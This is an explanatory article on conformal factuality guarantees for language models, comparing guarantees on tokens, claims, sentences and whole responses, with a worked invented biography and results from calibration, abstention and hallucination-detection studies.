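# Which unit of text should a factuality guarantee cover: tokens, claims, sentences or whole responses?

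## What is a factuality guarantee, and why does the unit matter?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mix true and false statements in the same fluent text. A factuality guarantee is a claim that a specified part of a model's output is correct with at least a chosen probability, under stated assumptions. Researchers usually obtain one by checking a sample of outputs and using the results to decide how cautious the system must be with new ones. A figure such as "90% correct" means little unless we know whether it counts words, statements, sentences or complete answers, because the same text can look reliable by one count and very unreliable by another.

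An invented example makes the difference concrete. Someone asks a chatbot about a botanist and gets this:

> Edda Marwick was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth on 4 March 1871. She studied in Vienna and described two species of alpine moss. In 1912 she won the Carrow Medal, and she died in Edinburgh in 1940.

A splitter (usually a language model with a suitable prompt) turns such a response into a list of claims, short statements that a checker can judge true or false one at a time. Here it might return eight:

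1. Marwick was Scottish.
2. Marwick was a botanist.
3. Marwick's birthplace was Perth.
4. Marwick's date of birth was 4 March 1871.
5. Marwick studied in Vienna.
6. Marwick described two species of alpine moss.
7. Marwick won the Carrow Medal in 1912.
8. Marwick died in Edinburgh in 1940.

Suppose a trusted reference work gives her birthday as 9 March 1871, and records that she was only a nominee for the medal in 1912. Everything else checks out. Then six of the eight claims are true, one of the three sentences is true, and the response as a whole is false. Language models emit text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at that level the damage looks tiny: "4" and "won" are wrong, two words out of 38. (Whether "4" is the sort of thing that can be false by itself is another matter.)

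Real responses are denser in claims. In *FActScore*, a benchmark built on biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 35 claims per response from the ChatGPT of the time, or 4.4 per sentence. Of its sentences, 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. They score claims instead of sentences mainly because a strict grader has to reject the supported part of a mixed sentence along with the rest, and annotators are likely to disagree about a "partly supported" label.

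### What counts as factual

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) defines an output y as correct when a reference y\* entails it (y\* ⇒ y), which roughly means that anyone who accepts the reference must also accept the output. The reference can be a single model answer, a set of Wikipedia pages or everything a search engine can reach. The mathematics works with any notion of entailment, as long as some judge returns yes or no and always returns yes for an empty output. This condition means that a system that deletes everything produces a response that counts as correct.

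A factuality guarantee is always relative to a reference and a judge, and both can be wrong. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that three were annotators' mistakes and one was due to Wikipedia contradicting itself. Judges also follow different rules. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as entailed, while Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and accepted only the supported ones. Two 90% guarantees may therefore use different definitions of "correct".

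### Split conformal prediction

Most of these guarantees rest on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use checked examples to choose a cut-off so that a stated error rate holds. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a system that deletes doubtful claims from biographies.

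1. Collect n prompts with the model's responses, and have a judge check every claim. This is the calibration set.
2. Give every claim a score, a number expressing how confident the method is that the claim is correct. The system will keep only claims that score above some threshold. For each response, find the lowest threshold that would have removed all its errors, which is simply the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If Marwick's birthday scores 0.55 and her medal 0.70, her response gets the number 0.70. A response without false claims gets −∞.
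3. Choose an error level α, the largest probability of failure that the guarantee allows. Sort the n numbers and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new prompt, score the claims and delete those at or below the threshold. Nobody needs to know which of them are true.

Step 2 reduces each response to one number, however many claims it contains. The case that the statistics count is the response.

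*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) used a calibration set of n = 30 responses. At that size, a 90% target sets the threshold at the 28th smallest number. A 95% target sets it at the 30th, so the worst response in the calibration set determines the threshold for all responses. A 97% target would require a 31st number, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the system deletes everything.

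The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places in the order without changing their joint distribution. The new response's number, still unknown, is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 31 numbers, leaving ties aside, so it lands among the lowest 28 with probability 28/31, or 90.3%. When it does, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new response. In general the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α. For claim deletion, Mohri and Hashimoto also prove an upper bound of 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the probability is not far above the target.

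This argument holds however poor the scores are, so even random scores would give an equally valid guarantee. But random scores would also force the system to delete true claims along with false ones, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the choice of score as the main factor in whether the result is useful.

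Exchangeability, however, is easy to violate. Suppose the calibration set holds biographies of famous people and the users ask about obscure ones. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported claims in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% for the most common subjects to 16% for the rarest, so a threshold strict enough for the famous people would probably let through many unsupported claims about the obscure ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested such filters on systems that answer from retrieved documents and found that the filters are not robust to distribution shift.

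### What "marginal" means

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over prompts, not for each prompt or topic. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case in which group A makes up 90% of a population and group B makes up 10%. A method that is always right about A and always wrong about B has 90% coverage, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee.

Milder versions of this problem occur with language models. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated one threshold jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks. The standard method met its target for the two topics combined, but its performance was uneven between them. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered responses were correct substantially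 less often when their subjects were likely to be rare in the model's training text. If Marwick is obscure, the chance that her filtered biography is error-free may be well under 90%, even though the guarantee remains true as stated. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), an exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible from finite data without strong assumptions.

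The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a team that deploys a system has drawn only one, so its true rate may be above or below the target. For a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates show that 1,000 calibration cases typically put the true long-run rate between 88% and 92%. With 30 cases, their formula gives a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so a true rate of 85% would not be unusual.

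### The unit scored, the unit edited and the unit promised

In the procedure above, the system gives scores to claims and it deletes claims. The guarantee is about something else: the whole of what remains. Cherian and colleagues write it as

P(some retained claim is false) ≤ α.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the claim about Marwick's mosses, though true, scored only 0.60. The system deletes the claims about the birthday, the medal and the mosses, leaving five. The 90% is the probability that a biography filtered this way contains no errors. The system scores and deletes individual claims, but the guarantee covers the whole response.

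Rehman and Yeh warn in their multi-hop study against reading the number as "90% of these claims are true". That reading differs greatly from the correct one. If exactly 90% of claims were true, biographies of eight claims would contain 0.8 false ones on average.

A system can also score a response as a whole and then show or withhold it (abstention), in which case all three units coincide. Or it could score claims but delete every sentence that contains a low-scoring one, which would remove Marwick's birthplace, nationality and profession along with her birthday. A designer cannot assume that a guarantee on small pieces carries over to a larger one. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that a coverage guarantee for each token does not guarantee that the sequence is correct. A guarantee on claims at least allows some calculation about larger units.

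### From accurate claims to error-free responses

Suppose a response has m claims, each true with probability p, and errors are independent. The response is then error-free with probability p^m. If m = 20 and p = 0.95, that probability is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For 90% of 20-claim responses to be error-free, p must be 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%.

| Claims in the response | Error-free if claims are 95% accurate | Error-free if claims are 99% accurate | Claim accuracy needed for 90% error-free |
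|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Marwick) | 66% | 92% | 98.7% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.5% |
| 35 (a *FActScore* biography) | 17% | 70% | 99.7% |

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but unrealistic, and dropping the assumption changes the answer a lot. If each response contains twenty claims and 95% of all claims are true, responses contain one false claim on average, however the errors are distributed. The share of error-free responses can be anywhere from 0%, if every response contains exactly one false claim, to 95%, if all the errors fall in one response out of every twenty and every claim in it is false.

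Clustering, where errors concentrate on certain prompts, is the more realistic departure from independence. If a model is 99.5% accurate per claim on four fifths of its prompts and 77% accurate on the rest, its overall claim accuracy is still 95%, but about 72% of its 20-claim responses are error-free, twice the figure under independence. The hard prompts account for a little over 70% of the failures. A designer who doesn't know how errors cluster can still use the 99.5% per-claim requirement, because the chance of at least one error in a response never exceeds the sum of the individual chances, here 20 × 0.5% = 10%.

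There is good reason to expect errors to cluster. Accuracy falls steeply for rare subjects. Min and colleagues also found that later claims in a biography were less accurate than early ones, and suspected that earlier errors lead to further ones. For example, a model that wrongly says Marwick won a medal may then describe the award ceremony.

Measurements on a recent model show how loosely the two levels hang together. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions from each of three question sets. These are the rates before any filtering:

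| Question set | Model | Claims supported | Responses with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT-6 Luna | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 66.8% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-6 Luna | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 64.8% |

On TriviaQA, the models are almost equal by claims but more than 18 points apart by responses. On Natural Questions, Llama leads by ten points on claims, while the response rates are nearly equal. Each model checked its own claims, so differences between the models are weak evidence. The gap between the claim and response rates within a row is more reliable, because the same judge produced both. That gap could come from clustering or from the number of claims per response, and the rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

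Developers have started to publish error rates for both claims and responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August 2026, reports the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one. The two rates can show different amounts of progress. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The reduction for responses is smaller because a response with fewer false claims may still contain one. Independent errors would produce these two figures if the older model averaged about one and a half false claims per response, which is plausible because the test used prompts on which users had flagged mistakes.

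## Can a guarantee on tokens say anything about truth?

The token is the smallest unit a guarantee can cover. It is also the most convenient, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and those probabilities can serve directly as scores. But a token-level guarantee is about how one particular reference text continues, which amounts to a guarantee of correctness in only a few kinds of task.

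### Prediction sets for the next token

At each step, a token-level method builds a set of candidate next tokens just large enough to contain the reference token with probability at least 1−α. The reference token is the one that comes next in some existing text.

A guarantee on tokens can build on nucleus sampling (or top-p sampling), a common way to generate text. The sampler ranks tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to more than p, and draws the next token from that group. If the model's probabilities were well calibrated, a group chosen with p = 0.9 would contain the token that actually comes next in a text about 90% of the time. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with OPT, a family of open models. The models were overconfident, so p had to be set higher than the intended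 coverage rate. Larger models were moderately more overconfident.

Split conformal prediction can correct p. For each calibration token, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens at least as likely as the reference token. This sum is the smallest p that would have included the reference token, and a high quantile of these sums becomes the new p. Ravfogel and colleagues did this separately for ten groups of contexts, sorted by how evenly the model spread its probability. The correction hardly changed the quality of the generated text.

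Words in running text are not exchangeable, since each depends on the words before it. Ravfogel and colleagues argued that the resulting loss of coverage is probably small, and they got similar results when they calibrated on a single token per sentence. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, tackled the problem directly. At each step, their method looks up the 100 calibration contexts that most resemble the current one inside the model, and gives the closest ones the most weight when it sets the threshold. The guarantee becomes

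P(reference token in set) ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢεᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i and εᵢ measures how much its distribution differs from that of the new case. Nobody can compute the last term in practice, so the size of the promise is unknown. In German–English translation with the smaller of two models, coverage was 83% against a target of 90%, and the sets averaged 17% of the vocabulary. Conformal nucleus sampling reached 99.5% on the same task, but with sets that averaged 94% of the vocabulary, which tells a user almost nothing.

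More recent work has run into the same problem with set size. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They gave it reading-comprehension questions and took the first token of the reference answer as the target. These are their results for a 90% target:

| Method | Coverage | Mean set size |
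|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2% | 847 tokens |
| Restricted vocabulary | 90.8% | 142 tokens |
| Sharpened probabilities | 76.4% | 3.1 tokens |
| Both changes | 89.7% | 4.3 tokens |

The restricted vocabulary leaves out control tokens, placeholders and every token whose probability never exceeded 0.00001 on a separate set of prompts. About 56,000 tokens remain. If the reference token is among them with probability r, coverage is at least (1−α)r, so the restriction lowers the guaranteed coverage only slightly as long as the new prompts resemble the old ones.

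Sharpening means lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much of the probability goes to the most likely tokens. Conformal calibration works with any score, so a threshold recalculated at the new temperature should have kept coverage near 90%, with or without the restriction. The drop to 76.4% therefore suggests a fault in the calibration. Kotla and Kotla also chose the temperature using the calibration data, which the standard proof doesn't allow. For these reasons, the 142-token figure is better evidence than the 4.3-token one.

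### Why covering tokens doesn't make a sentence true

A single token is neither true nor false. The "4" in Marwick's birthday is an error only in combination with the words around it. Kotla and Kotla report the set {Paris, the, a, located} for the prompt "The capital of France is". All four tokens can begin a true continuation, but "located" can also begin a false one, such as "located in Belgium".

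The guarantee also applies to the whole set of candidate tokens, but the reader sees only one token drawn from it. Suppose that when the model reaches Marwick's birthday, the set is {4, 9, 14}. Coverage holds at this step because the set contains the correct token, "9", but the model can still print "4".

Misses also accumulate over a sentence, as false claims do over a long response. At 90% coverage per token, if misses are independent, the sets contain every token of a 20-token sentence with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Higher coverage per token would raise this probability but require larger sets.

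The 12% measures the chance of covering one particular wording. It doesn't estimate how many sentences are true, because a true statement can be worded in many ways. "Marwick was born in Perth" and "Perth was Marwick's birthplace" state the same fact, but a method that compares tokens with the first will count the second as a failure. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), these equivalent forms make it intractable to define a score through the likelihood of all valid outputs.

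Coverage is also difficult to measure when the model writes freely. Ulmer and colleagues could measure it only by feeding the model the reference text up to each point. In normal use, a model continues from its own words. Once it has written that Marwick "won" a medal, a reference that calls her a nominee has no next token to compare with the model's.

### Tasks with one right sequence

These objections are much weaker when each input has only one correct sequence of tokens. For example, the only correct continuation of "1789+111=" is 1900. In *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023) studied two such tasks: adding integers and predicting the product of a chemical reaction, written as a string of symbols. They adapted beam search, which extends several partial sequences in parallel. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of these sequences,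 while the conformal version keeps every one that scores above a threshold for that step.

To set the thresholds, the method scores the first token of every correct calibration sequence and discards the fraction α of sequences with the lowest scores. It then scores the first two tokens of the remaining sequences, discards a fraction α of those, and so on. After L steps, at least a fraction (1−α)^L of the original sequences has passed every threshold. By exchangeability, a new correct sequence passes them all with at least that probability. This bound holds even if errors at different steps are dependent.

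| Task | Level per step | Guarantee for the sequence | Observed coverage | Mean number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5 steps | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Addition, 5 steps | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions, 50 steps | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Reactions, 50 steps | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

Here token-level thresholds do yield a guarantee about correct answers, but it applies to a list of candidates. At the stricter setting, a chemist would get 47 possible products on average, and the list would include the right one about four times in five. That could be useful if checking a candidate is much easier than finding one. A 99% guarantee per step gives a 95% guarantee for a short sum but only 60.5% for a reaction, which takes more steps.

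Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *COVER*, try to avoid this decay. If the correct sequence is missing from the final set, there must be one step at which it first dropped out. Dropping out first at step 3 and dropping out first at step 7 are mutually exclusive, so the probabilities simply add up:

P(correct sequence missing) = Σ P(first lost at step l, on a token from cluster m),

where the sum runs over all steps and clusters. A cluster is a group of tokens with similar score distributions, and each cluster gets its own thresholds, so that common tokens don't dictate the cut-off for rare ones. Instead of fixing α at every step, the method searches for thresholds that keep the total failure rate on the calibration data at or below α.

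The target therefore no longer depends on length. But the proven bound includes correction terms for limited data that accumulate over the steps, so longer sequences need more calibration data before the guarantee comes close to 1−α. The proof also assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is stricter than exchangeability. Chen and colleagues report no experiments. In open-ended writing, their guarantee would still cover only one wording.

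### What token signals are good for

A token's probability can still help show which statements are doubtful. The raw number is a poor guide, because it can be low for reasons unrelated to facts. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates uncertainty about which fact to state, the only kind that matters for truth, from uncertainty about what to mention next and how to phrase it.

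Their score, Claim-Conditioned Probability, tries to isolate it. For each word, the method takes the model's likeliest alternatives (ten in most of the experiments) and substitutes them one at a time. A small language model then judges whether the new text agrees with the original, contradicts it or does neither. The score is

P(alternatives that agree) / P(alternatives that agree or contradict).

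Suppose that after "born in" the model gives "Perth" 45%, "Dundee" 15% and "1871" 40%. "Dundee" contradicts "Perth", but "1871" begins a different statement, so it isn't counted. The score for "Perth" is therefore 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The claim's confidence score is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" counted as 1.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested this on biographies using AUC, the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their score had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.71 on four models, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of token probabilities. They warn that their score is "not bullet-proof" because it reflects only the model's internal state. A model that learned a falsehood in training may state it with high confidence.

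*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to do this kind of scoring at least 8.2 times faster than the leading methods. A model's uncertainty between "699" and "499" in a price is about a fact, while uncertainty between "an" and "the" is only about wording. The method tells the two apart with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that tend to have the same neighbours can usually replace each other, which suggests that they compete. On the most suspicious claims, up to the point where a fifth of the false ones had been caught, the method's average precision was 78%, against 69% for Claim-Conditioned Probability. Claim-Conditioned Probability was still slightly better overall.

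Token probabilities do much worse on some newer tests. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) compared claim scores on five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Three scores based on token probabilities, including Claim-Conditioned Probability, had average AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 to 0.55 on a broader set of topics. A simple alternative, the share of five sampled responses that support the claim, averaged 0.83 on biographies and 0.72 on the broader set, though these averages also include GPT-4o. One likely reason is that when one error leads to others, each new word looks probable given the earlier mistake.

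Other detectors use the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. They chose these entities because they have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the sentence ends. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check each entity by web search. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because only part of the entity may be wrong, such as the "02" in "born in 2002".

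On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also makes small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.71. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports further gains.

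An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. Obeso and colleagues' better probe caught 72% of invented entities at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. If a tenth of all entities are invented, then out of 1,000 entities the probe would flag 72 invented and 90 correct ones, and miss 28 invented ones. An answer with 20 entities would then have about a 57% chance of containing no undetected inventions, assuming independent errors. The labels are imperfect too. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. The probe can also miss false relations between real entities. If the Carrow Medal exists and Marwick was only a nominee, "won the Carrow Medal" is false but contains no invented entity for the probe to find.

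Detection scores like these are not guarantees. Researchers usually evaluate token-level detectors by precision and recall, as in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), and these figures describe performance on one test set. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes most current scores for language models as heuristics, with no guarantee that holds when the model, prompt or domain changes.

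A designer can base a guarantee on token scores, but has to calibrate the threshold on fact-checked examples of a larger unit. For instance, a system could control the error rate of whole responses by withholding any response in which at least one entity scores above the threshold.

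## What does a guarantee on the whole response promise?

A guarantee on whole responses can take two forms. A system can return a set of responses with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable, or it can give a single response or none, with a guarantee that it will rarely be wrong. Either way, a judge labels complete responses as acceptable or not, so a true answer need not fail just because its wording differs from a reference.

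### A set with at least one acceptable response

A language model can score every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible response. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling. For each prompt, their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Reject it if its probability under the model (adjusted for length) is too low, or if it overlaps too much with a response already in the set. Otherwise, add it to the set.
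3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. This score can simply be the probability of the best response in the set. Otherwise sample again, up to a fixed budget.

Three thresholds remain to be chosen: the minimum probability, the maximum overlap and the stopping score. Calibration tries many combinations. For each, it counts the calibration prompts whose final set contains no acceptable response, and tests whether the true failure rate could still exceed a tolerance ε. With 100 prompts and ε = 20%, a single combination passes at 95% confidence if at most 13 sets fail. Trying many combinations requires a stricter test, since one of them might pass by luck. The method then picks a passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

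The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities:

P( P(the set contains an acceptable response) ≥ 1−ε ) ≥ 1−δ.

The inner probability is over new prompts, and the outer one is over calibration sets. With ε = 20% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of possible calibration sets produce a system that succeeds on at least 80% of new prompts. This is stronger than the marginal guarantee of split conformal prediction, which only averages over calibration sets. But it requires independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

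Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a budget of 20 samples and δ = 5%:

| Task | Model | A response is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | A small image-to-text model | an automatic labeller extracts the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | its word overlap with a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| TriviaQA questions | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, case and punctuation |

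On all three, the average failure rate over 100 trials stayed within the tolerance. On TriviaQA, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a rule that always takes the same number of samples.

The sampling budget limits the coverage the method can guarantee. If each sample is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, then k samples all fail with probability (1−p)^k. When p = 60%, three samples are enough for 90% coverage. When p = 5%, it takes 45 samples, and a budget of 20 gives only 64% coverage. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns no set.

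Even a valid set may be of little use to someone who can't tell which response is acceptable. In an example from Quach and colleagues, the first two reports on an X-ray describe edema and hilar congestion that aren't there, and the third is acceptable. A radiologist can check the image and choose the third, but a patient can't. If 90% of sets contain exactly one acceptable report out of three, and the rest contain none, picking at random gives an acceptable report 30% of the time. A better selection rule may do better than chance, but the guarantee doesn't cover the report it picks. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* that choosing from the set afterwards may introduce selection bias.

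### One response or none

A system can avoid the choice by abstaining. It scores its response, shows it if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". There are two ways to measure how often such a system is wrong, and they can give very different numbers.

Suppose that a system receives 100 questions, answers 40 of them and gets 8 of those wrong. It has given a wrong answer to 8% of all questions, but 20% of its answers are wrong:

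- Wrong and answered, over all questions: P(answered and wrong) = 8/100 = 8%.
- Wrong among those answered: P(wrong | answered) = 8/40 = 20%.

Someone who has just received an answer needs the 20% figure. The 8% figure can fall without any answer becoming more trustworthy. If the system withheld a random half of its 40 answers, it would give wrong answers to about 4% of all questions, but about 20% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

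Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control the rate over all questions. This rate is the easier one to control because it can only fall as the threshold rises, since a stricter threshold never adds an answer. Their method chooses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers shown + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration questions. With n = 100 and α = 10%, it accepts up to nine wrong answers. The system above would pass, although a fifth of its answers are wrong.

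For the score, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro generate its likeliest response and ten random ones, and then estimate how many of the ten agreed with the first. They compared this agreement score with the response's probability under the model, on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited some place. The last column below is the third divided by the share answered:

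| Question set and target | Score | Wrong and answered | Questions answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 10% | Agreement | 7.1% | 35% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability | 6.2% | 46% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Agreement | 3.5% | 67% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability | 3.8% | 39% | 10% |

All four systems met their targets. But a reader might take "10%" to be the chance that a given answer is wrong, and on TriviaQA the actual chance was twice that when the system used the agreement score. The probability score did worse on Temporal Sequences, where Gemini often explained its reasoning at length. A long text's probability depends heavily on its length, so it is a weak indicator of whether the conclusion is right.

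Selective generation, a method from Lee and colleagues, controls the error rate among answered questions. This is harder because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. If it cuts the answers from 40 to 20 and the wrong ones from 8 to 5, the error rate rises from 20% to 25%. The simplest version of the method counts the errors among the calibration questions that the model would answer at a given threshold, then computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate. For 8 errors in 40 answers, the 95% limit is about 33%, so certifying even a 30% error rate would take more data or fewer errors. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports the lowest limit it can reach.

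Checking answers by hand is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a version that uses a language-inference model to label additional answers and limits how often that model wrongly approves one. They tested it on Natural Questions, aiming for 98% confidence that at most 25% of the answers given would be wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 73% of the questions and got 15.9% of those wrong. Alpaca-7B, a smaller open model, answered 32% and got 6.9% of those wrong. Both error rates are far below the 25% target, which suggests that the error bounds were loose and that the systems abstained more than necessary.

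### Who decides whether an answer is correct?

The simplest judge compares strings, which works badly for free-form answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the reference answer for who plays Draco Malfoy is Thomas Andrew Felton, so a string comparison counts the model's answer, Tom Felton, as an error. When they calibrated with exact match as the judge, the method couldn't certify the 25% target for either model, although people who checked the answers it did give found an error rate far below 25%.

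Word overlap is a looser test, but a sentence can pass it while contradicting the reference. Quach and colleagues measured overlap with ROUGE-L and accepted individual sentences that scored at least 0.4. "There is edema" and "There is no edema" score about 0.86 against each other.

Judges based on meaning avoid both problems. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define a semantic match relative to the question, so "London" and "Paris" match if the user asked for any European capital. Lee and colleagues require the output to entail the reference answer, the reverse of Mohri and Hashimoto's requirement that the reference entail the output. An output with false additions can therefore still count as correct. For example, if the question is where Edda Marwick was born and the reference answer is Perth, "Edda Marwick, who won the Carrow Medal, was born in Perth" would count as correct even though she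 never won the medal.

This happens with real answers too. Lee and colleagues list as correct a response that gives a film's release year but calls the film "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" instead of *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*. Their guarantee covers whether the question was answered correctly, so the response may still contain false statements.

The judge's mistakes also affect the guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues counted them by hand on 100 responses per question set. On TriviaQA, they treated a response as correct if it contained at least half of the reference's words, and this rule made no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences it made 13, and F1, a measure that also penalises extra words, made 45. They therefore had Gemini rate how similar each response was to the reference, and chose a cut-off that made four mistakes. With this cut-off, they calculate that the expected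 true error rate is at most five percentage points above the measured rate, so a measured 5% could mean a true error rate of 10%.

### When the model is consistently wrong

Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using general and medical questions and four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One score they tested was semantic entropy, which is zero when all sampled answers mean the same thing. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many answers had a semantic entropy of zero. Some of these were correct and others were wrong, so no threshold on this score can separate them.

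This matters most when the target is strict. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could bring the error rate among answered questions below 15% only if the system abstained on nearly every question. When Phillips and colleagues set the threshold to meet a strict target on the calibration data, the error rate on new questions was well above that target. They chose the threshold from the observed error rate, without the safety margin that a guarantee requires. With a valid margin, the system would probably answer hardly any questions.

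With one of the scores Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested, the system abstained every time on TriviaQA, given a 10% target and 800 calibration questions. This score compared Gemini's response with each of the ten extra samples separately and counted the matches. The count can't go above ten, so presumably too many of the responses that matched all ten samples were wrong.

Phillips and colleagues added a probe that predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe often gave different scores to answers that semantic entropy didn't distinguish. Adding it generally improved the ranking of answers and brought error rates closer to the chosen levels, but it didn't reliably improve the results for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. The probe must be trained on labelled examples, and the experiments cover only short answers.

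### Learning from users' feedback

All of these methods need a calibration set with checked answers, and they assume that future questions will resemble the ones in it. A deployed chatbot may receive only a thumbs up or down on the answers it shows, while its users' questions change over time. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for this setting that adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives.

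The method starts with 1,000 possible thresholds and gives each a weight. For every question, it draws one threshold at random according to the weights, answers or abstains, and then reduces the weights of thresholds that would have done badly. A single user reaction gives information about many thresholds. If the system shows an answer with a confidence of 0.7 and the user rejects it, every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same mistake. If the system abstains instead, every threshold above 0.7 would also have led it to abstain.

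The method controls the error rate among answered questions over the whole stream. This guarantee holds however the questions are chosen, even if an adversary picks each one after watching the system's past behaviour. However, the error rate may exceed the target α by an amount that shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. With 30,000 questions, the theorem allows an excess of about 7.5 percentage points at 95% confidence if the system answers everything, and about 14 points if it answers half.

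Actual results were closer to the target. In one test, GPT-5.4 answered questions about text passages in simulated conversations. After 15,000 questions, its error rate was about 11%, compared with a target of 10% and around 19% without abstention. A second test, also with a 10% target, used a stream of 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. GPT-5.4's error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and 13.8% when four fifths did. Across the different mixtures, the error rate was roughly 16% to 21% on Natural Questions but only 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. An average over the stream can therefore hide a high error rate on one topic, as a marginal guarantee can.

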